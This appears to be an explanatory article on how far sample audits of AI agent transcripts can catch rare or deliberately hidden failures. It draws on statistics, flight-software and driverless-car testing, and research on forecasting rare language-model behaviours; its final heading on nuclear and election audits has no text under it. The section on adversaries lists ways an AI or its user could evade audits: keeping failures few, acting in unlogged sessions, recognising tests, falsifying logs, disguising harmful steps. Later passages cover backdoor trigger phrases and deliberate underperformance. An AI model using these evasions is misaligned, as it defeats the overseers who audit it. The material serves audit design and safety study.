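# Can auditing a sample catch AI failures that are rare and deliberately hidden?

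## What a clean sample can and cannot show

An audit is a check of records or products against a claim about them. When there are thousands or millions of records, auditors usually do a sample audit, in which they pick some items by a stated rule and use them to judge the rest. For example, customs officers open some of the cartons in a shipment of fruit, and bank examiners pull some of the loan files. The mathematics of sampling is old and mostly undisputed.

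Companies that run AI agents now also audit by sampling. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, opening files, running commands and calling other software. Each run leaves a log, or transcript, of the agent's instructions, stated reasoning, actions and their results. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) notes that test runs can take 100 million to a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, far more than people can read, so reviewers read a sample. Sampling works well for common faults but badly for rare ones, and worse still if the system, or a person using it, has a reason to put the failures where nobody will look.

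### The chance of missing every failure

Suppose a company has one million agent transcripts. In 100 of them, the agent did something harmful, such as copying customer data to an outside server, but nobody at the company knows this. The company's reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find nothing wrong.

The failure rate p, the share of failures in the population, is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. A transcript drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, which is 0.9999. Two in a row are harmless with probability (1 − p)^2, and n in a row with probability

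(1 − p)^n.

For n = 1,000 this comes to 0.905, so the reviewers had about a 90% chance of seeing no failure even though the file contained 100. Their detection probability, the chance of finding at least one, was a little under 10%.

In practice the company does not know p. It knows that 1,000 reads turned up nothing, and it has to ask how high the rate could be before such luck becomes implausible. By convention statisticians draw the line at 5%: they look for the rate at which a clean sample would come up only one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

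p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. For 1,000 clean reads it is 0.299%. There is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

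The company may therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that at most about 3,000 of its million transcripts are harmful. That claim is true, but the bound is 30 times too high to distinguish 100 failures from none. If the reviewers had stopped after 300 clean transcripts, the bound would have been 1%, or 10,000 harmful transcripts. The US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gives its examiners nearly the same figure. Its *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) requires 299 items without an exception to claim that the rate is below 1%.

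Surgeons face the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. They calculated that the upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series, and thought it premature, even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

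Solving the same formula for n gives the number of transcripts the company must read to reach a chosen confidence C: n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 harmful transcripts, the company must read about 30,000.

Two habits can make a clean result unreliable even when everyone is honest. One is drawing a new sample after a bad result. If 1% of the transcripts were harmful, a company that kept drawing fresh samples of 299 would have about a 50% chance of getting a clean one by the fourteenth draw, and could then publish it. The OCC forbids examiners to change the tolerance rate or the confidence level once they have picked the items. The other habit is reporting a zero without the sample size. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined how AI developers report their test results,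 points out that 0% with no denominator and no rounding convention does not necessarily mean zero events. A developer who rounds to whole percentages could report 0% after four failures in a thousand.

### Counting failures instead of rates

The formula (1 − p)^n treats the population as endless. A real file has N items, D of them failures, and reviewers do not read the same transcript twice. The exact chance of missing everything is then

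C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction compares the samples that avoid every failure with all possible samples. For the company the correction is tiny: the 30,000 reads shrink to about 29,500. It starts to matter when the sample is a sizeable part of the file. A standard for plant-health inspectors, IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), issued under the International Plant Protection Convention, sets that point at 5% of the lot.

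If a file contains D failures and reviewers read a fraction f of it at random, each failure escapes with probability 1 − f, and all D escape with a probability of about (1 − f)^D. Reading 3% of the transcripts therefore gives roughly a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 failures, whether the file holds ten thousand transcripts or ten million. The number of transcripts the auditor must read grows with the file when the concern is a fixed number of failures, but hardly depends on the file's size when the concern is a failure rate. Ten thousand clean reads are strong evidence against a 1% failure rate in a file of any size, but weak evidence against five catastrophic failures in a file of a million.

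If there is only one failure (D = 1), the probability of detecting it equals the fraction of transcripts read. To have a 95% chance of finding one harmful transcript in the million, the company must read 950,000. In the plant inspectors' table, detecting one infested unit in a lot of 1,000 likewise takes 950 checks for 95% confidence and 990 for 99%.

If auditors check 2% of everything, their chance of finding a problem depends on the size of the lot. In an IPPC example where a tenth of the units are infested, a 2% sample finds the infestation 19% of the time in a lot of 100 units and 99.8% of the time in a lot of 3,000. The OCC handbook states in a footnote that examiners cannot rule out a non-zero failure rate unless they have tested the whole population.

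### Reviewers who miss things

All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they read. Real reviewers tire, skim or lack the background to see what a command did. Their sensitivity, s, is the share of failures they recognise when they read them. The chance that a sampled transcript reveals a failure therefore falls from p to ps, and the chance of finding none in n transcripts becomes (1 − ps)^n.

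At 70% sensitivity, the chance that 30,000 reads will find at least one of the 100 failures falls from 95% to 88%. Getting back to 95% takes about 43,000 reads by the simple formula, or slightly fewer by the finite one. The zero-failure bound rises from 3/n to 3/(ns), where s is the sensitivity, so the company's 1,000 clean reads are compatible with up to about 4,300 harmful transcripts.

The finite-population formula gives these numbers of reads for a 95% chance of at least one find in the million:

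| Harmful transcripts in the file | Reads if the reviewer misses nothing | Reads at 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 430 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,300 |
| 100 | 29,500 | 42,200 |
| 10 | 259,000 | 370,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 | impossible: reading everything gives 70% |

The last row shows a limit that no sample size removes. Reading all million transcripts once eliminates sampling error, but the company's confidence that it would have caught a single failure still cannot exceed the reader's sensitivity.

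Mohl and colleagues applied this arithmetic to AI transcripts. They estimated how many clean transcripts would rule out a rate of 5% or more for flaws in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models: about 75 if people read them at 80% sensitivity, and about 120 if an AI scanner reads them at 50%. Plant inspectors use the same numbers, which appear in the IPPC's table for 95% confidence at the same rate and sensitivities.

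The weak point is s, the reviewer's sensitivity, because the 80% and 50% values were assumptions, though chosen to be conservative. Measuring sensitivity requires failures to show the reviewer, and when failures are rare, there are few to use. Mohl and colleagues found so few clear violations in their natural transcripts that they created some to develop their scanners, though they excluded these from the final performance figures. Planted failures give an accurate estimate of s only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

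### Failures that share a cause

Failures usually occur in groups, so harmful transcripts cluster by day, customer or type of task. For example, a broken tool can cause errors for every agent that calls it that afternoon, or one malicious customer can open fifty sessions.

Clustering can hurt the audit if the reviewers draw transcripts in groups. If they pick each transcript separately from the whole million, clustering doesn't change their chance of finding at least one failure, because that chance depends on how many failures there are, not on how they are grouped. But reviewers often take whole groups, since reading one customer's sessions together is quicker than reading scattered ones. Suppose the file consists of 10,000 batches of 100 transcripts, and the reviewers read ten whole batches. If the 100 failures are scattered evenly, the reviewers still have nearly a 10% chance of finding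 one. If all 100 are in a single batch, the chance falls to ten in ten thousand, or 0.1%, which is the same as if they had read only ten transcripts drawn separately instead of 1,000.

Most real cases fall between these extremes, and IPPC gives an approximation for them. Someone who opens k boxes of m items each, with an average failure rate f, misses everything with a probability of about

(1 + mθ)^(−kf/θ),

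where θ measures how strongly the failures clump. With θ at 0.1, the ten batches give the company a detection probability of 2.4%, which about 240 separate draws would match. Unfortunately θ is usually unknown. The standard's practical advice is to split the population into strata, such as growers or packing sheds, and to sample from every one of them.

Shared causes weaken a claim more when it concerns future runs. A random draw from a finished file supports a statement about that file, but a statement about what the agent will do next month requires the runs to be roughly independent trials of the same process. Thirty attempts at one task are mostly evidence about that task. The developers' reports examined in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* show how easily the counts can mislead. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single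 task, an Anthropic figure counted tasks that were each attempted thirty times, and a Google report on its Gemini models used between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. None of these totals can be used directly as n in the formula. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical certificates for agents on multi-step tasks, likewise cautions that its results hold only under assumptions the audit does not test, including that behaviour carries over from the test to actual use.

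### What the auditor already knew

The 95% in a zero-failure bound describes the method. If the true failure rate equals the bound, an auditor will still draw a clean sample 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, meaning a view of which rates were likely before the sample was drawn, which Bayes' rule combines with the result.

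A clean sample can be strong evidence against a high rate of harm, but it barely helps to distinguish one low rate from another. Suppose the company's managers cannot decide whether the file holds 100 harmful transcripts or 50. A clean sample of 1,000 is almost equally likely in either case, and it multiplies the odds on the higher figure by only 0.95. If 1% of transcripts were harmful, however, a clean sample of that size would arise only about once in 23,000 draws. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this contrast to red-team evaluations, in which people or programs try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. It argues that a clean score is useful evidence about common harms, although some critics have concluded that it is almost no evidence at all. When the choice is between a harm rate of 1% and half of that, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4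 times as much evidence as a result with one harmful output. When the choice is between 0.01% and half of that, which is closer to the company's situation, the result with one harmful output is about 26 times as much evidence as the clean one.

When a clean sample provides such weak evidence, a good prior can supply much of the missing information. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent, the dye that radiologists inject before a scan, has long caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. Few doctors would believe that a similar product was so much riskier. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior centred on the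 old agent's rate, with a 5% chance that the new one is more than five times as bad. After the 167 patients, their 95% limit is 0.11%. They also show that no choice of prior is neutral. Several priors meant to express ignorance are in common use, and in this example they put the limit anywhere from nearly zero to 1.8%.

The company could do the same. Suppose it had already read 10,000 transcripts of the same agent doing the same work and found one failure. With that record as its prior, the 95% limit after the new clean sample is about 270 harmful transcripts in the million, compared with 3,000 from the sample alone. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the old reads, which alone gave a limit of about 300. The prior is therefore only as good as the match between past and present conditions. If the company has since replaced the model or given it access to new systems, the old record no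 longer describes the agent being audited. And a record from a time when nobody was hiding anything is no guide to the rate of hidden failures.

A cautious upper limit can also mislead when it is used in another calculation. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after the newborn daughter of one of them became the first to test positive in a screening programme, following about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-alarm rate gave a chance of less than 2% that she had the disorder. Using their own estimate of the rate, based on what doctors knew of the test, gave a chance of about 5%. A reviewer whose AI scanner raises its first alarm after thousands of transcripts faces the same problem, because overstating the false-alarm rate out of caution makes the alarm too easy to dismiss.

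### Random samples and risk-based samples

Most auditors with limited time would look where they expect trouble rather than read transcripts at random. Suppose the agent had access to passwords in 50,000 of the million transcripts, and 60 of the 100 harmful ones are in that group. Reading 1,000 random transcripts from the group gives a 70% chance of finding at least one harmful transcript, compared with 10% for 1,000 drawn from the whole set.

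A clean result then bounds the failure rate only in the 50,000 transcripts, not in the other 950,000, which contain 40 failures. If the reviewers also pick items by instinct inside the group, there is no bound at all. In an example from the OCC handbook, examiners look at 24 of a bank's 100 doubtful commercial loans, including all four in the two worst categories, and find five that the bank had booked wrongly. They may report those five and should look for the cause, but they may not say that 21% of the loans are wrong, because they chose the loans most likely to be wrong. For the same reason, they could not have used the confidence tables if they had found no errors.

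Picking items without any system is no substitute for using a random number generator. The IPPC calls this haphazard sampling and warns that an inspector may favour certain boxes without realising it. Taking every thousandth item from a random start is a statistical method, but it is unreliable if the failures recur at a similar interval. A sensible company would run a targeted audit to catch failures and a random one to estimate how many there are, and would report the two separately.

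### When someone chooses where the failures go

So far, chance or a common cause has determined where the failures fall. An adversary, either the AI system itself or a person using it, might instead choose where to put them in order to escape the audit. This does not help if the sample is properly random. Every set of 1,000 transcripts is equally likely to be drawn, so the chance that the sample misses all 100 failures depends on how many there are, not on which transcripts contain them.

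This result holds only if the draw is random and stays secret until the adversary can no longer react to it. The safest way to ensure secrecy is to draw the sample after the events, from records that nobody can still change. A risk-based sample fails as soon as the adversary learns the selection rule. In the example above, the adversary would move its 60 failures out of the transcripts with passwords. Even with a perfect draw, the adversary still has five ways to evade detection, which are illustrated below with real cases.

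1. Keep the failures few. An adversary that can do its damage in one transcript faces a detection probability of 0.1% from the company's 1,000 reads. More reading helps, but at the rate in the table above.

2. Keep the failures off the sampling frame, the list from which the reviewers draw. If the agent does its harm in a session that the company never logs, or logs in another system, even a reading of the full million will miss it. Ordinary audits have this gap too. In one OCC example the examiners draw at random, quite correctly, from a spreadsheet of loans that the bank's own management supplied.

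3. Predict or recognise the check. Someone who knows that reviewers take every thousandth transcript, and where they start, can use the other 999. A system that can tell a test from ordinary work can behave well during the test, and the clean sample is then an accurate picture of its behaviour under test and of nothing else. Kaur notes that AI models can already underperform on purpose in evaluations that they detect.

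4. Falsify the record. The reviewers draw a fair sample of transcripts, but the transcripts no longer match what the agent did, because someone has deleted a step or written a false result into the log. Careful reading cannot make up for this if the reviewer has nothing besides the log to check it against.

5. Make a bad item look harmless to the reviewer. Here the record is complete and true, and the harmful step is in plain view, perhaps as a routine backup that happens to go to the wrong server. The adversary is attacking s. If disguise cuts the reviewers' sensitivity from 70% to 7%, the company needs more than 420,000 reads for a 95% chance of noticing one of its 100 failures, and if they still believe the 70%, they will stop at 43,000.

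## Failures too rare to test for: flight software, driverless cars and language models

Engineers faced failures too rare to observe long before AI companies did, though nobody was hiding those failures. Under civil aviation rules, each essential system on an airliner should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a rate of 10^-9 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought this reasonable because 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and every aircraft has many critical systems.

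By the rule of three, showing that rate at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

### Ways around the billion hours

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for a way to shorten reliability testing and found none that worked. Their target was a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. One copy of such a system would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but they noted that makers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

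Running the tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a little over a year of testing is enough. A flight control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

Repairing the program as faults appear doesn't solve the problem either. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the failure-rate trends of six small experimental programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

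The most attractive idea was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the aircraft follows the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three runs in 10^12. At one run per second, the system's probability of failure is about 10^-8 per hour. Engineers seem to have reached that level by testing each version only to a modest standard.

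But people make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without independence, the three-version system's hourly failure probability could be anything up to about 1%. Testers also can't check independence at the low failure rates that matter. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would estimate a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the true one.

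Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with Bayes' rule. They showed that if an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate and watches a program run for t hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing. The assessor must therefore see a billion hours without failure before giving the program a 50% chance of lasting another billion. Anyone who tests for 1,000 hours and claims a median time to failure of a million hours must have more or less believed that claim before the test began.

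Neither paper found a full substitute for testing. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept targets they can test or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and they liked neither option. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs, small changes to products with a long record, mathematical proofs of particular properties, and separate subsystems for the functions that matter to safety. They also wanted engineers to design the wider system so that no single program has to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines did this by limiting claims for safety software to a failure probability no lower than 10^-4 per demand. Testers can check that figure with about 30,000 demands without a failure, and a plant that needs more protection has to add a separate safety mechanism.

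The certification guidelines that aviation regulators used at the time prescribed good development practice for software. They set no numerical failure rate because no method of estimating one was trustworthy enough. *Design for Validation* proposes building systems whose reliability does not depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. It quotes an official of the British Civil Aviation Authority, who acknowledged that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software but had certified it anyway. The decision may have been sound, but it rested on judgement about how the software was developed, and a clean test record could not have replaced that judgement.

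### Driverless cars and the human death rate

Driverless cars have a less demanding target because human drivers kill people much more often than airliners fail. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, they found that 275 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

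The same zero-failure formula applies, with miles in place of transcripts. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the record would have been compatible with a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers.

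The requirement grows if anyone dies. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the mileage that would still support the same claim:

| Deaths during the driving | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 580 million |
| 5 | 960 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 44. Chance alone moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so a difference of ten or eleven is only just distinguishable from chance. According to the same paper, the models from RAND, the driver-assistance company Mobileye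 and the carmaker Volvo relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The paper proposes a method for records with between zero and ten fatal crashes. This criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula.

The safety claims a company can make about its driverless cars therefore depend on which harm it counts. Suppose its cars have driven 100 million miles without a driver, killed nobody and injured 40 people. Zero deaths are consistent with a rate of up to 3 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate, so the company cannot yet say that its cars kill fewer people. US drivers injured about 77 people per 100 million miles in 2013, and the upper limit on the fleet's injury rate is about 52, so the company could claim with some confidence that its cars injure fewer people than that average. It could make this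 claim well before it could make a similar one about deaths. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries assumes that the cars' fatal crashes are simply the worst of their ordinary ones, but a software fault might cause a kind of crash that rarely happens except at high speed.

Both claims also need a fair comparison. The national average covers motorways, country lanes, snow and drunk drivers, while a taxi fleet may stay in a few cities. The average also changes. In 2024 it was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which would lower the 275 million to 250 million. Software updates are harder to deal with. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that only a long run without trouble can show that it hasn't. So miles driven by last year's software are evidence about this year's only if the changes were harmless.

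Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before they went on sale. After release, a company that puts cars into service gradually will collect the miles needed, but its passengers and other road users bear the risk while it does so.

### How far prior evidence can go

A prior can supply some of the evidence that testing cannot, but Bayes' rule in its usual form requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly. With conservative Bayesian inference, a method from research on software reliability, assessors state only the part of their belief that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement is least favourable to the claim being assessed.

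Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most b, where b is higher than ε. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at ε. It puts the remaining 10% just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After t failure-free miles or hours, confidence in the claim is then at least

θe^(−εt) / (θe^(−εt) + (1 − θ)e^(−bt)),

where θ is the initial confidence, here 0.9.

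For driverless cars, this can greatly reduce the test driving needed. If assessors start out 90% confident that a car is at least ten times safer than a human driver, they need 76 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If they start at 50%, they need about 300 million miles. This is slightly more than RAND's figure because the method makes the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 50% probability.

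For flight software, the reduction in testing time hardly matters. Assessors who start with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 10^-10 per hour still need 830 million failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence that it is below 10^-9. A feasible test of 100,000 failure-free hours would raise their initial 90% confidence by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

Prior evidence can help more when the claim is modest and there is reason to think the software has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini's assessor with no prior view gave a program a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already had. An assessor who is 90% confident that the program has no faults can put that chance at 97% or more, even under the least favourable assumption about the other 10%.

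The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n earlier projects. For someone who began with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But the earlier projects must resemble the new one and must be known to have succeeded. If success means 10^-9 failures per hour, nobody could have confirmed it by testing in those projects either. A mathematical proof doesn't depend on such testing, but it can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match the machine or its surroundings.

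### Forecasting from near misses

Companies that release language models face a similar gap between testing and use. A safety evaluation may contain a few hundred or a few thousand queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. But developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers in that they can measure how close a model came to failing.

A model picks its words partly at random, so a query it refuses at first may succeed on the five-hundredth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A thousand refusals give only a zero-failure bound of 0.3%. A thousand elicitation probabilities also show how close the worst queries came to producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, use these probabilities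 to forecast what a larger number of queries will produce.

They first draw perhaps 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use. For each query they estimate the elicitation probability p, either by reading off the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones. They convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Then they take the ten highest scores and, for each, record the share S of queries that scored at least as high, which is one in a thousand for the highest score, two in a thousand for the next, and so on.

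Extreme-value theory, which statisticians also use for floods and record temperatures, gives a reason to expect a pattern at this end of the range. For many distributions the logarithm of S falls in nearly a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit the line

log S = aψ + b

to the ten points. In a deployment with n queries, the worst is likely to be about a one-in-n query, so they set S to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

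On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query in a test has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of one in 10,000. The natural logarithms are −13.8 and −9.2, so the factor is two thirds. The test may have produced no harmful answers, but extending the line gives an elicitation probability of 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million.

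A deployment can also be dangerous even when no single query is, because many small probabilities can add up. If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms, where p is each query's chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this aggregate risk and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

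To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was off by 2.4 orders. Fitting a line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. In the best-known result, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time.

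Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller test sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also had a model answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of instructions. When no instructions in the small test had made the model prefer the bad answer, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. These were artificial questions with two possible answers, and a model's choices on them may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent.

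A clean sample is compatible with any failure rate below 0.3%, so even a forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can tell a developer whether to expect trouble. The forecast extends a straight line fitted to only ten points, and another sample of queries can tilt that line noticeably. The 1,000 queries may also be too few to reach the range where the straight-line pattern begins. The largest deployment in the tests was a thousand times bigger than the evaluation. Jones and colleagues think that reaching billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but Butler and Finelli's objection to reliability models applies here too, that success in the range people can test is little reason to trust a model far outside it. The forecasts have a record that others can check up to a thousand times the size of the evaluation, and beyond that they are a reasonable guess.

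### Estimating a probability without seeing the event

In an earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied much rarer events in much smaller models. They tried to estimate the chance that a random input makes a model produce one particular token, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on more than 4 billion inputs.

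One approach was importance sampling, in which the program draws inputs from a different distribution, chosen to make the rare token more likely, and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more common than in the original distribution, each success with it counts as a thousandth of a success. The correction is exact, so the estimate is right on average. But if the program's search finds no inputs that produce the token, its estimate is zero.

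Their other approach does not need to find an input that produces the token. The program records the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token, and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into more than 4 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This works if the two parts vary independently, the same kind of assumption that the three-version flight computer depended on. Here too, the program checks only a weaker condition, that the parts are uncorrelated.

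Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was usually the better of the two. Wu and Hilton remained interested in using activations because a method that does not have to find a bad input might work when finding one is too hard.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to overstate their probabilities. They also noticed that Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a company would not have. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, none of which is hard to measure. If one in ten activations passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on through nine thresholds, the final event has a probability of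 one in a billion.

The new method was less biased in two of the three models and about equally biased in the third. But the older method erred towards overestimates, so it could score better when underestimates were penalized heavily. A safety auditor might well prefer overestimates too. All this work concerns models with at most four layers, single tokens and input distributions that the researchers specified exactly. Nobody can specify exactly what users will type into a commercial model, so these methods are still far from being able to audit one.

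### Audits that change course

Forecasters fix their sample in advance, but people who test AI systems often try a few cases, follow up whatever looks suspicious, and stop when they are satisfied or out of time. Ordinary statistical methods aren't valid for this kind of testing, for the same reason that bank examiners may not keep drawing samples until one comes out clean. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, worked out what such an audit can establish.

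The audit tests two competing hypotheses. The model's hypothesis is that the system meets a required standard in every group of inputs above a minimum size. The auditor's hypothesis is that this auditor's search method will find, within a set budget of cases, a group where the system falls short. The audit can reject the model's hypothesis by finding enough failures, reject the auditor's by searching long enough without success, or end undecided.

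The test works like a series of bets. Suppose the standard is 90% correct answers and the auditor suspects that the system gets only 70% in some group. She starts with one dollar and bets all her money on each case. A wrong answer triples her money, because it is three times as likely at 70% accuracy as at 90%, and a right answer costs her 22% of it. If the system meets the standard, her money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. This holds however she chooses the next group and whenever she stops, which makes the test "anytime-valid". If the first three answers were wrong, she would have 27 dollars and could report a failure.

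A system takes longer to pass than to fail. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than guesswork before she has used up her budget, since her search might still succeed until then. Only after that can she start a second series of bets, that the system does better than the standard. If she bets on 95% accuracy against a standard of 90%, the system must give 56 right answers in a row for her to reach 20 dollars.

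A pass then means only that this search, with this budget, did not lead to a failing group. It applies to the whole system only if the auditor's method is certain to find a failing group eventually whenever one exists, and even then only as the budget grows without limit. In their experiments with a system that had a planted weakness in chemistry questions, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed it. The result was mathematically correct, because the system had survived those particular audits, but a customer would probably have taken it to mean the system was sound. An auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases.

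The minimum group size, which Zhou and colleagues set at 5% of inputs, also matters for rare failures. In the company's file of a million transcripts, a group of that size holds at least 50,000. Even if all 100 harmful transcripts fell into one such group, the system would have behaved well in at least 99.8% of it and passed any standard below that. An auditor can choose a smaller group size and a stricter standard, but the rarer the failures the audit has to catch, the larger the budget it needs. Adaptive audits suit weaknesses that affect a whole kind of task, such as when a hospital program reads housing problems in patients' notes less reliably than other details.

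### When the tail is unlike the sample

All these methods assume that unseen failures resemble observed cases in some measurable way. The mileage calculation works only if next year's roads and software are like last year's. Jones and colleagues' method works only if the worst queries in use lie on the line through the worst ones in the test. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling needs signals that can guide a search to the rare input, and an adaptive auditor needs early results that point towards the weak group. When there is no adversary, engineers can judge whether these conditions are likely to hold, and can check some of them by monitoring the system in service.

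An adversary can deliberately make the assumption false. Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training so that it obeys any request containing a certain phrase and otherwise refuses as before. If none of the 1,000 queries in a test contains the phrase, every elicitation probability comes from the model's ordinary behaviour. The ten highest may fall on a perfect line, and the forecast for a million ordinary queries may be correct. But the line can't reveal the phrase's effect, because the probability jumps from tiny to nearly 1 when the phrase is present instead of rising gradually. A search that improves its input one word at a time may therefore show no progress as it gets closer to the phrase. Even without a secret phrase, a model that recognises tests could mislead the forecasters by keeping its measured probabilities low.

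Jones and colleagues tested only adversaries who do not adapt, and name adaptive ones as a problem for later work. More queries from the same source would make the line steadier but would help little with the secret trigger phrase. The person who knows the phrase can send it as often as he likes, so he controls how often the model fails in use.

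## Sampling against an adversary: nuclear inspections and election audits

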